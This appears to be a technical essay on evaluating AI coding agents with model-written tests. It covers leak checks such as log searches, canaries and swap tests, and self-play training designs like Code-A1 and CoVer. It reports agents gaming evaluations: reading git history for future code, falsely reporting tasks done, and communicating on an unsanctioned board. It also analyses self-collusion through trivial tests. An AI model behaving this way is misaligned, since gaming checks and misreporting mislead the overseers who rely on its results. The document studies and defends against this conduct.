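A specification often allows several correct results, and a test writer may accept only the one it had in mind. RepoZero requires outputs to match character for character, so a JavaScript program that prints `1` where Python prints `1.0` would fail even if the calculation is right. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found this kind of error outside programming. Of 150 audited failures, 16 were correct work that the checker rejected. In eight of those, the agent reached the goal by a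 valid route that the checker did not recognize.

Under Rehan's rule, test writers may write a test only if they can point to the clause in the specification that requires the expected behaviour. Where a word is vague, the specification gives examples. Without these examples, one test might require an agent to ask what "top customers" means while another requires it to answer straight away, and no agent could pass both.

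Missing detail can also make tests too weak. In one project that Qi and colleagues studied, the requirements named a few fields of a server's response, but the developers' tests compared the whole response. Only 9 of 320 passing generated tests caught everything that the developers' tests did. When one of the researchers rewrote 17 of these requirements to make the full comparison explicit, the number of Luna's tests that did so rose from 2 to 14. A clearer specification can therefore recover some of the loss without revealing any code, although this result is a best case because the researcher knew what the developers' tests checked.

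#### Missing bugs peculiar to one program

Suppose a solver follows the reversal rule in `circular_shift` but counts the digits with `int(math.log(x, 10)) + 1`. In Python, rounding puts the logarithm of 1000 just below 3, so the program counts three digits instead of four. It then treats a shift of 4 as exceeding the number of digits and returns the reversed string "0001" instead of "1000". The formula works for 999 and 10,000. Nothing in the specification suggests testing 1000 with a shift of 4, so a test writer that never sees the code would include it only by luck.

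## How to check that the separation held

Suppose a solver's `circular_shift` wrongly returns "123" for the number 123 and a shift of 6, and a test written in a separate session expects the same result. The test writer may have seen the program and copied its answer, or may have misread the specification independently. The test looks the same either way. Evaluators therefore need to check both whether information passed between the writers and whether their errors are correlated.

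Whether the two writers exchanged information and whether they make the same mistakes are separate questions. Writers who exchange nothing can still share a misreading, and a test writer that sees a correct program despite the separation may still write good tests. A measure of overlap such as the Z score for shared failures doesn't show how the overlap arose.

The table lists the main checks. "Documented" means published evaluations have used the check, and "proposal" means the check follows from the reasoning below but isn't established practice.

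| Check | What it looks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting inputs and file mounts | information that could cross | documented |
| Searching logs | information that did cross | documented |
| Planted markers | information that did cross | documented for other leaks, a proposal between test writer and solver |
| Swap test | any effect of the program on the tests | proposal |
| Grading every solver with every test writer | linked errors | documented for translation and LLM judges, a proposal for generated tests |
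| Fresh and shared sessions of one model | how much of the link comes from access | documented for fault detection, a proposal as part of a grid |
| Comparing a sample with trusted tests | wrong programs that pass | documented |
| False acceptance for each pair | linked errors and weak tests | documented for LLM judges, a proposal for generated tests |

### Inspecting inputs and file mounts

The simplest check is to save exactly what each writer received, including the full prompt, mounted folders, environment variables and network rules, and look for anything that came from the other writer.

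A configuration file only records what the evaluators intended, so it's better to test the barrier from the inside. Before each run, *RecreationWorld*'s evaluators probe it from the agent's low-privilege account. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) suggest going further and telling an agent to cheat. They propose treating the environment as secure enough if the agent can't break in after spending, say, $10,000 on computation, though they don't present this as a guarantee.

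Channels that could break the separation are easy to overlook. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares four coding agents, whose account could not read the hidden tests or the reference solutions. But the author discloses that the test software had left API keys for four model vendors in every agent's environment. Network rules limited what the agents could do with the keys. A list of mounted folders would not show that the keys were there.

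In another example, NIST, the US standards institute, reports that users of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark found agents searching a repository's git history for later versions of the code. The prompt contained nothing suspicious, and the agents were supposed to have the repository folder.

### Searching the logs

An agent's log records the commands it ran, the files it opened and the replies it got. Evaluators can search it for the names of hidden files and for text from the other writer's work. An odd variable name or a comment from the solver's program is a better search term than an expected output such as "321", which a test writer will produce anyway if it reads the specification correctly.

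*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), a study in which agents wrote solvers for logic problems, combined several checks. To supplement a review of the transcripts, a script searched the agents' commands for signs of internet access, such as `curl`, remote Git operations and package managers. GPT-5.6 Luna checked the submitted code for copied-in solvers, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged the flagged cases. The researchers discarded and reran seven runs, and a second audit flagged none of the replacements.

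NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also uses models to review logs. In one system it describes, three models each rate their confidence that an agent cheated, from 1 to 10, and NIST reports cases that average at least 5. The team started with deliberately oversensitive reviewer models, because a person can dismiss false alarms but won't see cases the models miss. The models became more reliable when they also had the intended solution.

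Qi and colleagues searched their test writers' logs for access to files derived from the developers' own tests. Where they found such access, they regenerated the affected tests in a stricter sandbox, following a rule they had set in advance. Without such a rule, evaluators might rerun only the results they dislike.

A search can find only what the log contains, so *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), a benchmark for designing computer hardware, records the whole session, including file changes and evaluation outputs. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend monitoring file access from outside the agent's environment. An agent's own report can't replace these records. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, there were 11 steps in which Codex CLI reported its work as done but the hidden tests failed. Undetected contact is a practical concern. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*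 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluator METR, found that supposedly isolated evaluation agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

### Two published audits

Yan and colleagues audited OpenSkill, whose verifier writes tests without access to the benchmark's hidden tests. They checked that the agent's code accepts only the task instruction and the environment files, so a test path can't be passed to it as an argument. They confirmed that the container never held the hidden tests and that the skill-building loop never runs them. They also searched the run logs and found no reference to hidden test files in the agents' actions. The only related entries were final results, which the system recorded after the agent had exited.

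This is a fairly thorough audit of one barrier, but the log search would miss several things. It would miss the pass-or-fail bit that can reach the verifier, because the bit contains no file name. Yan and colleagues know about it from the design. The filter on web searches removes the benchmark's name and its spelling variants, but a page could describe the same task without that name. The most important gap for independence is that the search covered traces of the hidden tests but not of the creator's code. Because the verifier works in the creator's container, evaluators would also need to search the verifier's commands for the names of the creator's scripts.

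Even a perfect audit would not have shown that the verifier's tests were good, since they accepted 25 of 43 wrong results.

The other audit looked for access to reference answers. In *Reliable LLM-Generated Programs for High-Energy Physics Experiments through Graph-Grounded Software Knowledge*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write programs for 275 tasks in ROOT, a C++ framework for analysing particle-physics data. They stored the answers outside the folders open to the generator and used a fail-closed access policy, which refuses access if it can't confirm permission. In one setup, they prepared all the context in advance and switched off the model's tools. Their audits of the runs found no access to the reference answers.

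But the answers may also have been available elsewhere. Each reference answer is a ROOT tutorial program, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro had earlier turned into a task description. In the main experimental condition, the system retrieves up to three complete files from ROOT's official tutorials and puts them in the prompt. Sun and colleagues describe the benchmark and the retrieval collection as distinct, but an access audit can't show whether a permitted tutorial contains the same program as a forbidden answer file. Comparing the text of every retrieved file with the reference answer would help settle that. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the solutions as well as the task descriptions, and it may have learned the tutorials in training because they are public.

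*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, reports that the records inspected in its audit exposed no answers to the model. The paper notes that the audit is neither a formal proof about information flow nor a check of every execution path.

### Planted markers

A planted marker, or canary, is a unique string that evaluators put where only one writer should see it. For example, they could add a random string to a comment in the solver's `circular_shift`, then search the test writer's tests, notes and commands for it.

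*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) uses markers to detect leaked passwords and keys. Each marker sits where a real credential would be and ends in six random letters or digits. That allows about 2.2 billion endings, so a match points to a single task. The evaluators search nine output channels for the markers.

*AgentFairBench* (2026) also looks for near-copies, counting a string as a match if it is within about four character edits of a 28-character marker. But the same marker appears in both the public repository and the unpublished part of the benchmark, so a match alone doesn't show which of them leaked. A different marker in every folder would be better for generated tests.

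Abdelnabi and colleagues want it to become common practice to put markers in everything an agent might read during an evaluation. Finding a marker in the test writer's output is strong evidence of a leak, but finding none is much weaker evidence of isolation, because a test writer can read the whole program and use its logic without copying a comment.

Markers that carry meaning might survive paraphrase better. *ContextLeak* (2025), which measures how private examples leak from prompts, tried random characters, rare words and false statements such as "The sun rises from the west". Evaluators could adapt the false statements by leaving a note in the solver's folder, after the solver finishes, saying that a shift of 97 must return an empty string. Nobody would infer that from the specification, so a test that expects it would reveal a leak even if it shared no wording with the note.

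### The swap test

Log searches and markers work only if information is recognizable when it passes between the test writer and the solution writer. A swap test measures the information's effect instead, so it can also detect paraphrased content and leaks through channels that nobody logs.

1. Prepare two versions of the solver's workspace that differ only in the program. One contains the faulty `circular_shift`, which returns "123" for a shift of 6, and the other contains a correct one, which returns "321".
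2. Run the test writer many times with each version in place, using a fresh session and the same specification every time.
3. Compare how often the tests expect "123".

If the writers are isolated, the program can't affect the tests:

$$P(\text{tests} \mid \text{specification, program A}) = P(\text{tests} \mid \text{specification, program B})$$

A test writer that tends to misread the task will expect "123" equally often in both conditions. The main advantage of this check is therefore that a blind spot shared by the test writer and the solution writer doesn't trigger it. Evaluators need to compare distributions over many test suites rather than single suites, because a model writes different tests each time.

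Suppose 30% of suites expect "123" when the correct program is in place and 50% do when the faulty one is. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 90 runs per version. Fewer runs are enough if the fault is more unusual. If the faulty program returned "999" for every large shift, hardly any isolated test writer would expect that output, so a single test expecting it would be good evidence of a leak. If the leak influenced 5% of runs, 60 runs would have a 95% chance of showing it at least once.

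A leak would probably change the tests. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, tests were much less accurate when the prompt included incorrect code. *Coding Triangle* reports that showing models a correct human solution improved their tests, especially on hard problems. Evaluators should still run a positive control, in which they deliberately paste the program into the test writer's prompt. If the comparison can't detect this leak, a negative result is only weak evidence that the separation held.

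Some designs let the tester run the program, so the tests may legitimately depend on what the program does. Evaluators can then replace the program with one that behaves identically but uses different names and structure. If the tests change, the tester is probably reading the code. This check would suit the *Scientific Coding* study, where the tester had a compiled file it might have been able to decode.

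Evaluators can also run the check in reverse, by changing the hidden tests and seeing whether the solver's programs change. Neither version detects memorized answers, because the model's weights stay the same.

### Grading every solver with every test writer

Evaluators can check whether errors are linked by having several models write both programs and tests, then running every model's programs on every model's tests. Here is an invented result for two models, in percent of programs that pass.

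| | Tests by model A | Tests by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Programs by model A | 80 | 70 |
| Programs by model B | 68 | 78 |

Models A and B average 79 on their own tests and 69 on each other's, an own-test advantage of 10 points. Each model also outscores the other on its own tests, A by 12 points and B by 8.

As with the earlier grid of wrong programs, one model's row isn't enough. A's programs score 10 points higher on A's tests than on B's, but that could be because A's tests are easier. To rule this out, we also need to know how B's programs score on both sets of tests.

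*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compared models' verdicts on code with test results, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5 overrated its own code by an average of 0.13 and code from CodeLlama 7B by 0.14, so the first figure alone is not evidence of favouritism. GPT-4 did show a slight preference for its own code.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts, translated all the texts and graded the translations. On average, each model ranked itself first. The paper measures this bias as the rank a model gave itself minus the average rank the other two gave it, so a negative number means the model favoured itself. Claude's figure was −0.55, but only −0.09 when Claude wrote the texts and an independent metric graded the translations. Evaluators of code can make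 a similar split by having the model choose only the test inputs and using a reference solution to compute the expected outputs.

A grid can be small. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) had four models each judge ten drafts from every model, including itself, for a total of 160 assessments. With so few drafts, only large biases would stand out.

The models in the grid should come from different families, since a model related to model A may share some of its blind spots and inflate the cross scores. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem with LLM judges. GPT-120B's self-preference score rose from 1.00 to 1.26 when the reference panel excluded its family.

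An advantage can also come from style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude chose its own solutions over DeepSeek's 11.8 points more often than a neutral third model did. Much of this difference came from a preference for documented code, and normalizing the code reduced it to −1.1 points. Comments don't affect test results, but conventions shared by the tests and the program can, such as returning the text "321" instead of the number.

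### Separating access from shared blind spots

The 10-point advantage in the invented grid has at least two possible causes. If each model wrote its program and its tests in one conversation, its tests could draw on the code, while the tests behind the cross scores were written in separate sessions without access to it. In that case, the advantage could come from the same model writing both the program and the tests, from the test writer seeing the code, or from both.

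To separate them, evaluators can have each model write its own tests twice, once in the conversation that produced the program and once in a fresh session. All the tests must run on the same saved programs. The results might look like this:

| Source of the tests | Programs by A | Programs by B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, shared session | 80 | 78 | 79 |
| Same model, fresh session | 74 | 72 | 73 |
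| Other model, fresh session | 70 | 68 | 69 |

Sharing a session accounts for 6 of the 10 points, and using the same model accounts for the other 4. Konstantinou and colleagues have already compared sessions, though only for faulty programs.

Copied mistakes may not account for all 6 points. A test writer that has seen the program may also get function names and return types right, so fewer correct programs fail its tests. Technical faults can affect one cell more than another, as the limit on Claude's replies did in Otterson's first experiment.

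The 4 points measure only the extra overlap within one model. If A and B both read `circular_shift` as an ordinary rotation, the numbers in all three rows go up and the differences between them stay the same. The grid can't reveal a mistake that every model makes, so evaluators also need a way to tell which passing programs are wrong.

### Estimating false acceptance for each pair

To check the separation, evaluators usually run a sample of programs on tests they trust, such as tests that experts wrote and verified. They then count how many programs fail the trusted tests but pass the generated ones.

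Trusted tests can also miss faults. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) audited 20,375 submissions that AtCoder's official tests had accepted. Agents wrote new tests from the problem statement and one human solution, and these tests exposed real bugs in some of the submissions. When trusted tests miss a fault, the faulty program counts as correct. Generated tests probably miss many of the same subtle faults, so the measured rate of false acceptance is likely too low.

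Tests derived only from the reference solution can miss extra behaviour in the program being evaluated. In *ScenEval*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2024) tried to close this gap. They used EvoSuite, a conventional test generator, to derive one set of tests from the reference solution and another from ChatGPT's program, and ran both sets on both programs.

In the pass-rate formula, false acceptance is *m*. It depends on both writers, so each pair needs its own estimate:

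$$m_{ij} = \frac{\text{wrong programs by solver } i \text{ that pass the tests by writer } j}{\text{wrong programs by solver } i \text{ in the sample}}$$

The wrong programs should be the solver's real failures, because mutants or another model's mistakes may be easier to catch. The table shows the 95% Wilson interval if 30% of the wrong programs pass. The last column uses the Rogan–Gladen correction to convert that interval into a range of accuracy estimates for a solver with a true accuracy of 60% and an observed pass rate of 69%, if the tests accept 95% of correct programs.

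| Known-wrong programs | Interval for m | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% to 52% | 40% to 68% |
| 50 | 19% to 44% | 49% to 66% |
| 100 | 22% to 40% | 53% to 64% |
| 200 | 24% to 37% | 55% to 63% |
| 400 | 26% to 35% | 57% to 62% |

About 100 wrong programs are enough to tell a poor pair from a good one. If none of them pass, m is probably below 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two pairs with m at 30% and 40%, you need about 350 wrong programs for each pair, or fewer if both test writers grade the same programs.

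These numbers assume that the wrong programs are unrelated. If 100 of them come from 20 tasks, five per task, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only about as much information as 100/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 33 independent ones. Using more tasks is better than sampling more programs from each.

Collecting wrong programs takes more attempts when the solver is strong. A solver that is right 60% of the time produces 100 wrong programs in about 250 attempts, but one that is right 95% of the time needs about 2,000. Every test writer's tests can be run on the same programs, so five models need only 500 wrong programs to cover all 25 pairs of test writer and solver.

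### What to disclose

NIST noticed that it was running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, but only by reading transcripts that other evaluators had published. A report on an evaluation with generated tests should therefore include:

- the model, version and session used for each role, including whichever model wrote or reworded the specification
- everything each writer could read, including network access and feedback between attempts
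- the logs that the evaluators searched, the search terms, and the channels that no log covered
- the number of runs flagged, discarded and rerun, and whether the evaluators fixed the rule for this in advance
- any known leak, even one that seems harmless
- each solver's scores on its own model's tests and on other models' tests
- false acceptance and false rejection for each pair, with intervals, the number of wrong programs and tasks, and the source of the trusted verdicts
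- the transcripts, or a representative sample if the rest would reveal hidden tests

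## Testers that read the code, checked against a reference

A test writer that can't see the solution would find the digit-counting error in `int(math.log(x, 10)) + 1` only by luck, but one that reads this line and knows how Python rounds logarithms would try powers of ten first.

But seeing the code can also lead the test writer to give wrong expected outputs, as earlier experiments showed. Letting the test writer read the code is therefore reasonably safe only if the expected outputs come from something the program can't influence, such as a reference solution, and the test writer gains nothing when a program passes.

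### What reading the code adds

*Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for programming contests with two kinds of tester. The Oracle agent builds tests from the problem and confirms each expected output with an independent judge, such as a known correct solution. The Hacker agent inspects the candidate program, guesses what kind of bug it has, and builds inputs to trigger it. The table shows results with GPT-5.4 on programs whose correctness the researchers knew. The last column is a calculation that assumes half the programs are correct.

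| Tester | Wrong programs rejected | Correct programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 79.8% | 96.1% | 83% |
| Hacker | 85.2% | 91.8% | 86% |
| Both | 90.6% | 95.4% | 91% |

The Hacker caught more wrong programs but also rejected about twice as many correct ones. The two agents together accepted more correct programs than the Hacker alone, presumably because the Oracle's certified answers corrected some of the Hacker's mistaken rejections. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro showed the same pattern. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading the code, because the Hacker also uses very large inputs that a test writer could build from the problem's stated limits alone.

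### How one model can collude with itself

The second condition, about what the test writer gains, matters most in training. Suppose one model plays both roles. As solver, it earns P, the share of tests its program passes. As test writer, it earns half of 1 − P, so that it has a reason to write demanding tests. Its total reward is

$$P + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-P) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}P$$

When one model writes both the program and the tests, its total reward is highest if every test passes. The model therefore does best by writing trivial tests, which the test-writing reward was meant to prevent. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this self-collusion in *Code-A1*. They argue that a single model can't safely read its own program while writing tests, but that it writes generic tests if the program is hidden.

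The argument about collusion depends on how training assigns credit. If training adds the two rewards together, a model that writes both programs and tests has an incentive to write trivial tests. If it credits each test only with the test-writing reward, a trivial test still earns less than a demanding one, even when one model plays both roles. Wang and colleagues did not observe the collusion, because they did not train one model to play both roles while able to read its own program. They support their claim by citing a 2024 paper on reward tampering by Denison and colleagues.

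### Code-A1 step by step

Code-A1 uses two models with opposing rewards. Its training data consists of 9,688 hard programming questions, each with a reference solution.

1. The code model writes eight programs for a question.
2. The test model reads the question and one of the programs, then writes eight suites of five tests. Its prompt calls the program "Buggy Code" and asks for inputs that exploit gaps in its logic.
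3. A script runs every test input through the reference solution and discards inputs that crash or repeat. If the test model wrote a wrong expected output, the script replaces it with the reference solution's output and keeps the test.
4. The script runs the program on the new tests and on those in the "Mistake Book", a store of tests that earlier programs for the same question failed.
5. Training updates both models. The script adds newly failed tests to the store and removes old ones once programs have passed them often enough.

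Let P_new be the share of new tests that the program passes, P_old the share of stored tests it passes, and V the share of tests that were valid as the test model wrote them. The rewards are

$$R_{\text{code}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{\text{old}} + P_{\text{new}})$$

$$R_{\text{test}} = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}} + 1}{2}$$

The code model's P_new is an average over all the suites for its program. If the store has no tests for the question, the code model's reward is P_new, and the fraction in the test model's reward becomes 1 − P_new. The main experiments used α = 0.5.

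Suppose the code model writes the faulty `circular_shift` that always rotates, and the store is empty. The test model writes five tests, four of them easy and correct. The fifth shifts 123 by 6 and wrongly expects "123". The script changes this to "321", and the program fails the test. The code model's reward is 0.8, and the test model's is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the test model had written "321" itself, its reward would have been 0.6.

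With the correction, the two models' shared misreading produces a test that exposes the fault, provided the test model picks a large enough shift. The misreading would otherwise have gone undetected.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes. The table shows average success rates on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. In self-play, a single model wrote both the solutions and the tests, and it wrote the tests from the question alone.

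| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21% | 60.84% | 68.35% |
| Tests supplied with the questions | 56.23% | 65.14% | 70.37% |
| Self-play with the program hidden | 55.88% | 64.67% | 70.39% |
| Code-A1 | 56.95% | 66.15% | 70.72% |

Code-A1 came first at every model size, but its lead over training with the supplied tests was only 0.35 to 1.01 points. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so some of that lead could be noise. Wang and colleagues describe the supplied tests as human-annotated, but the title of the paper that introduced the dataset, KodCode, calls it synthetic. Models may therefore have written some of the tests and reference solutions.

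### Separate models or a reference solution?

Two experiments at the smallest size help separate the effects: the self-play baseline and a version of Code-A1 whose test model was not given the program.

| | Program hidden from test writer | Program visible to test writer |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 55.88% | not tested |
| Two models | 55.00% | 56.95% |

With the program hidden, two models did slightly worse than one, so separating the models did not help by itself. Showing the program added 1.95 points when there were two models. No experiment gave a single model access to its program, so the results don't show whether it would collude.

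Every version appears to have used the reference solution, so the experiments can't show what would happen without it. But the rewards suggest it is essential, because without it the test model could earn its reward by writing impossible expected outputs. V also depends on the reference solution, because the script has no other way to check whether an expected output is right.

In another experiment that supports this, the test model supplied only inputs and the reference solution supplied all the outputs. The test model became much worse at writing complete tests, but the code model's average fell by just 0.36 points, to 56.59%, so the test model's expected outputs had contributed little to the code model's performance.

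The reference solution doesn't prevent trivial tests, though, since it passes them too. The opposing reward, which favors difficult tests, prevents them. When Wang and colleagues removed that reward by setting α to 1, the test model settled on trivial tests.

Code-A1 gives its two models independent incentives, but the models themselves are not very independent. Both start from the same checkpoint, and the test model differs only by some preliminary training in the test format, so they begin with nearly the same knowledge and blind spots. Code-A1 therefore relies on the reference solution to correct misreadings that the two models share.

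### CoVer's single model

*Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) describes CoVer, which keeps a single model for both roles and changes the reward for each role. For each task, the model writes 16 programs and, without seeing them, 32 tests. A script removes invalid and duplicate tests, including tests that pass and fail exactly the same programs as another test, and keeps 16.

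The script also runs the programs on trusted tests that come with the task. Let y be the share of these that a program passes. As solver, the model earns y, so passing its own tests earns it nothing. As test writer, it earns the mutual information between y and E, which records whether each program passed the generated test:

$$I(E;y) = \sum_{e,v} P(e,v)\,\log\frac{P(e,v)}{P(e)P(v)}$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It would be high even for a test that good programs fail and bad ones pass, so CoVer sets the reward to zero unless better programs tend to pass. The reward is also zero for a test that every program passes, because the result doesn't help distinguish better programs from worse ones.

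One task asks how many sequences of N positive integers have the product M. Eight of the 16 programs were correct. The test with N = 3 and M = 12, which expects 18, accepted all eight correct programs and one wrong one, and scored 0.685. The test with N = 1 and M = 1 scored 0 because it accepted all 16 programs.

A test that nine of 16 programs pass can earn at most 0.685, so this test lost no reward by accepting a wrong program. That can happen because there are few programs and y can take many values. If every program had a different y, any test that nine programs passed would earn 0.685, as long as better programs were even slightly more likely to pass. Nunez and Najafirad say that no correction for small samples is needed, but this example suggests that one is.

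CoVer raised a 7B model's average success on five benchmarks from 30.18% to 35.94%. Training only the solver role on the trusted tests gave 33.51%, so learning to write tests seems to have improved the model's programs, even though the tests it wrote were never used to grade them. A second CoVer run with the same settings scored 0.61 points lower. That difference is small compared with CoVer's gain but larger than Code-A1's lead at 7B, although the two papers used different benchmarks.

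Rewarding tests for being passed instead of for being informative gave 33.91%. In the paper's main text, a test earns this simpler reward if all correct programs pass it, but in the appendix the reward is the share of all programs that pass. Trivial tests earn the maximum under both definitions, but only the second favours them over demanding ones. No experiment removed the trusted tests.

CoVer removes the incentive to collude without adding a second model, which suggests that separate weights aren't necessary for that. But it needs trusted tests for every task, and its test writer can't tailor tests to a particular program. In one task, a program had to copy one list to another but used `A = B`, which in Python makes both names refer to the same list, so a later change to one also changed the other. The program passed all 16 generated tests but failed four of the eight trusted ones. To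 expose the fault, a test must copy a list, change one of the two lists, and then read the other. A test writer that saw `A = B` would have had good reason to try this.

### Comparing outside references

Code-A1 and CoVer use different outside references, a reference solution and a set of trusted tests. Mutants and general properties are two other options.

| Outside reference | Errors it removes | Errors it still misses |
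|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | wrong expected outputs | its own mistakes, and faults that no chosen input triggers |
| Human tests | mistakes in model-written inputs and outputs | cases the authors overlooked or misread |
| Mutants | suites that run the code but check little | misreadings already present in the original program |
| Properties | outputs that break a general rule | wrong outputs that obey the rule |

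**A reference solution** helps only if it doesn't contain the mistake it is meant to catch. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) tested this by training a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to read "at most n" as "less than n" and to count "the k-th smallest" from zero. The model then wrote tasks, each with a specification and a program, and trained on whichever of its own answers matched an answer key.

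In some runs, the answer key was the output of the model's own program, which shows what the program computes but not whether the model understood the task. In the first round of one of these runs, the key contained the misreading in all 431 of the "at most" tasks that the researchers could check. After three rounds, the model still gave the right answer on no more than 3% of attempts. In other runs, the key came from a second program, which the original model, without the added misreadings, wrote from the same specification. The share of right answers then rose to between 23% and 58%.

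The original model made mistakes too, counting "the k-th smallest" from zero on 5–8% of those tasks in one group of runs and 26–34% in another.

Even a correct key sometimes had little effect. Training kept a task only if the model matched the key on one to seven of eight attempts. The model misread "the k-th smallest" so consistently that it almost never matched a correct key, and training therefore discarded most of the tasks that could have corrected it. Code-A1's training method has a similar limit because it depends on differences between attempts at the same question. If all eight programs implemented `circular_shift` as an ordinary rotation, they would all fail a correct test for the reversal rule, and the code model would learn nothing from that test.

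Human-written tests don't depend on a model for inputs or outputs, but people can overlook cases. One Code-A1 problem is to find all unique sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. The code model's program passed the supplied tests but could return the same set more than once. After training, the test model wrote tests that exposed the fault, such as `[-2, 1, 1, 1, 1]` with a target of 0. Wang and colleagues present this as a benefit of reading the program, but the problem requires unique sets, so a careful test writer could have found the case without the code.

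Mutants can substitute for real bugs only in some settings. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) compared mutation scores with the detection of real bugs in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, using 101,123 tests from 11 models for 318 Java methods. When the models worked from correct code, those with higher mutation scores tended to catch more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.863. Among suites from the same model, the correlation was weak. Mutation scores can therefore help an evaluator choose a test-writing model, but they are little help in deciding which of its suites to trust.

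Mutation testing doesn't work if the original program is faulty and the aim is to find that fault. It starts with tests that pass on the original program, which excludes any test that exposes the bug. If the original `circular_shift` ignores the reversal rule, a suite that expects the wrong output "123" can still get an excellent mutation score.

**Properties** are rules that any correct output must satisfy. For example, `circular_shift` must return exactly the digits it received. A test of this rule would catch a program that drops the leading zero from "010", and nobody would need to work out the full expected output. It would miss the reversal fault, because "123" and "321" contain the same digits. A property can also be based on a misreading of the task. In an ordinary rotation, adding the number of digits to the shift changes nothing, so shifting 123 by 1 and by 4 should give the same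 result. For `circular_shift`, the correct results are "312" and "321", so a test based on that property would reject a correct program.

These references work best in combination, because human tests and properties can reveal mistakes in a reference solution.

### When no reference exists

Some systems that seem to need no reference still depend on one during training. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, notes that CURE, an earlier self-play system, uses no reference solutions but labels its programs with trusted tests. If a system has neither reference solutions nor trusted tests, the test writer must supply the expected outputs.

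Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, measured what happens then. They used 170 subtly faulty programs, each passing between 50% and 95% of the trusted tests. Models either wrote tests from the task description alone or also saw the faulty program and were asked for a test it would fail. The researchers used a correct solution only to score the results. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how often the expected output was right when the input triggered the fault.

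| Model and method | Input triggers the fault | Expected output is right | Both | Right output when the fault is triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, task only | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with program | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained with UTGen | 42.0% | 58.0% | 20.2% | 48% |
| GPT-4o, task only | 23.9% | 57.3% | 17.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, with program | 54.5% | 60.4% | 33.3% | 61% |

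Seeing the program helped the 7B model find inputs that trigger faults, but its expected outputs became less accurate, and the share of useful tests barely changed. Prasad and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off, because the correct outputs are often hardest to work out by hand for the inputs most likely to expose a fault. The faulty program may also have misled the model. GPT-4o's overall accuracy didn't fall, and it wrote almost twice as many useful tests when it saw the program, but about four in ten of its fault-triggering inputs still had a wrong expected output.

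These results look better for code-reading testers than those of Konstantinou and colleagues, who found that seeing a faulty program lowered fault detection. One likely reason is that Prasad and colleagues asked for a test that the program would fail. That request is risky if nobody knows whether the program is faulty, because a correct program can fail only a test whose expected output is wrong.

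Prasad and colleagues developed the UTGen training method to improve both sides of the trade-off. It has a model introduce errors into correct programs, keeps test inputs for which the correct and faulty versions produce different outputs, and takes the expected outputs from the correct version. The model then learns to write such tests from the task and the faulty program alone. UTGen needs reference solutions only during training.

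*ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed set of faulty programs with a changing one. During training, a second model supplies new wrong programs that pass the current test, so the test writer keeps facing faults it has missed. The test writer gets a reward for exposing a fault only if the reference solution produces the output the test expects, which removes the incentive to write tests that no correct program could pass. On a different set of faulty programs, 37.0% of tests from the resulting 7B model had correct expected outputs and exposed the fault, compared with 16.2% for UTGen.

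Since many tests are still wrong, Prasad and colleagues added two safeguards for debugging. First, the model works out each expected output eight times and takes the most common answer, discarding the test if agreement is too low. Second, the method keeps a change to the program only if more of the generated tests pass. With both safeguards, the 7B model repaired 37.5% of a broader set of faulty programs, compared with 26.2% without the repeated answers and 34.4% without the rule for keeping changes. Neither safeguard corrects the error if the model misreads the problem the same way each time.

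Whether it's worth showing the test writer the program also depends on how obvious the faults are. On programs with obvious errors that people had introduced, the untrained 7B model repaired 79.8% using tests written from the task alone and 75.3% using tests written with the program in view. On the 170 subtle faults, tests written with the program in view did better, with 24.1% repaired compared with 17.1%.

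When they had no reference solution, Wang and colleagues had Code-A1's trained 3B test model write tests from the question alone, without seeing the programs. They used these tests to pick the best of 16 programs. The chosen programs were correct 67.8% of the time, compared with 67.5% when the test model was used without that training.
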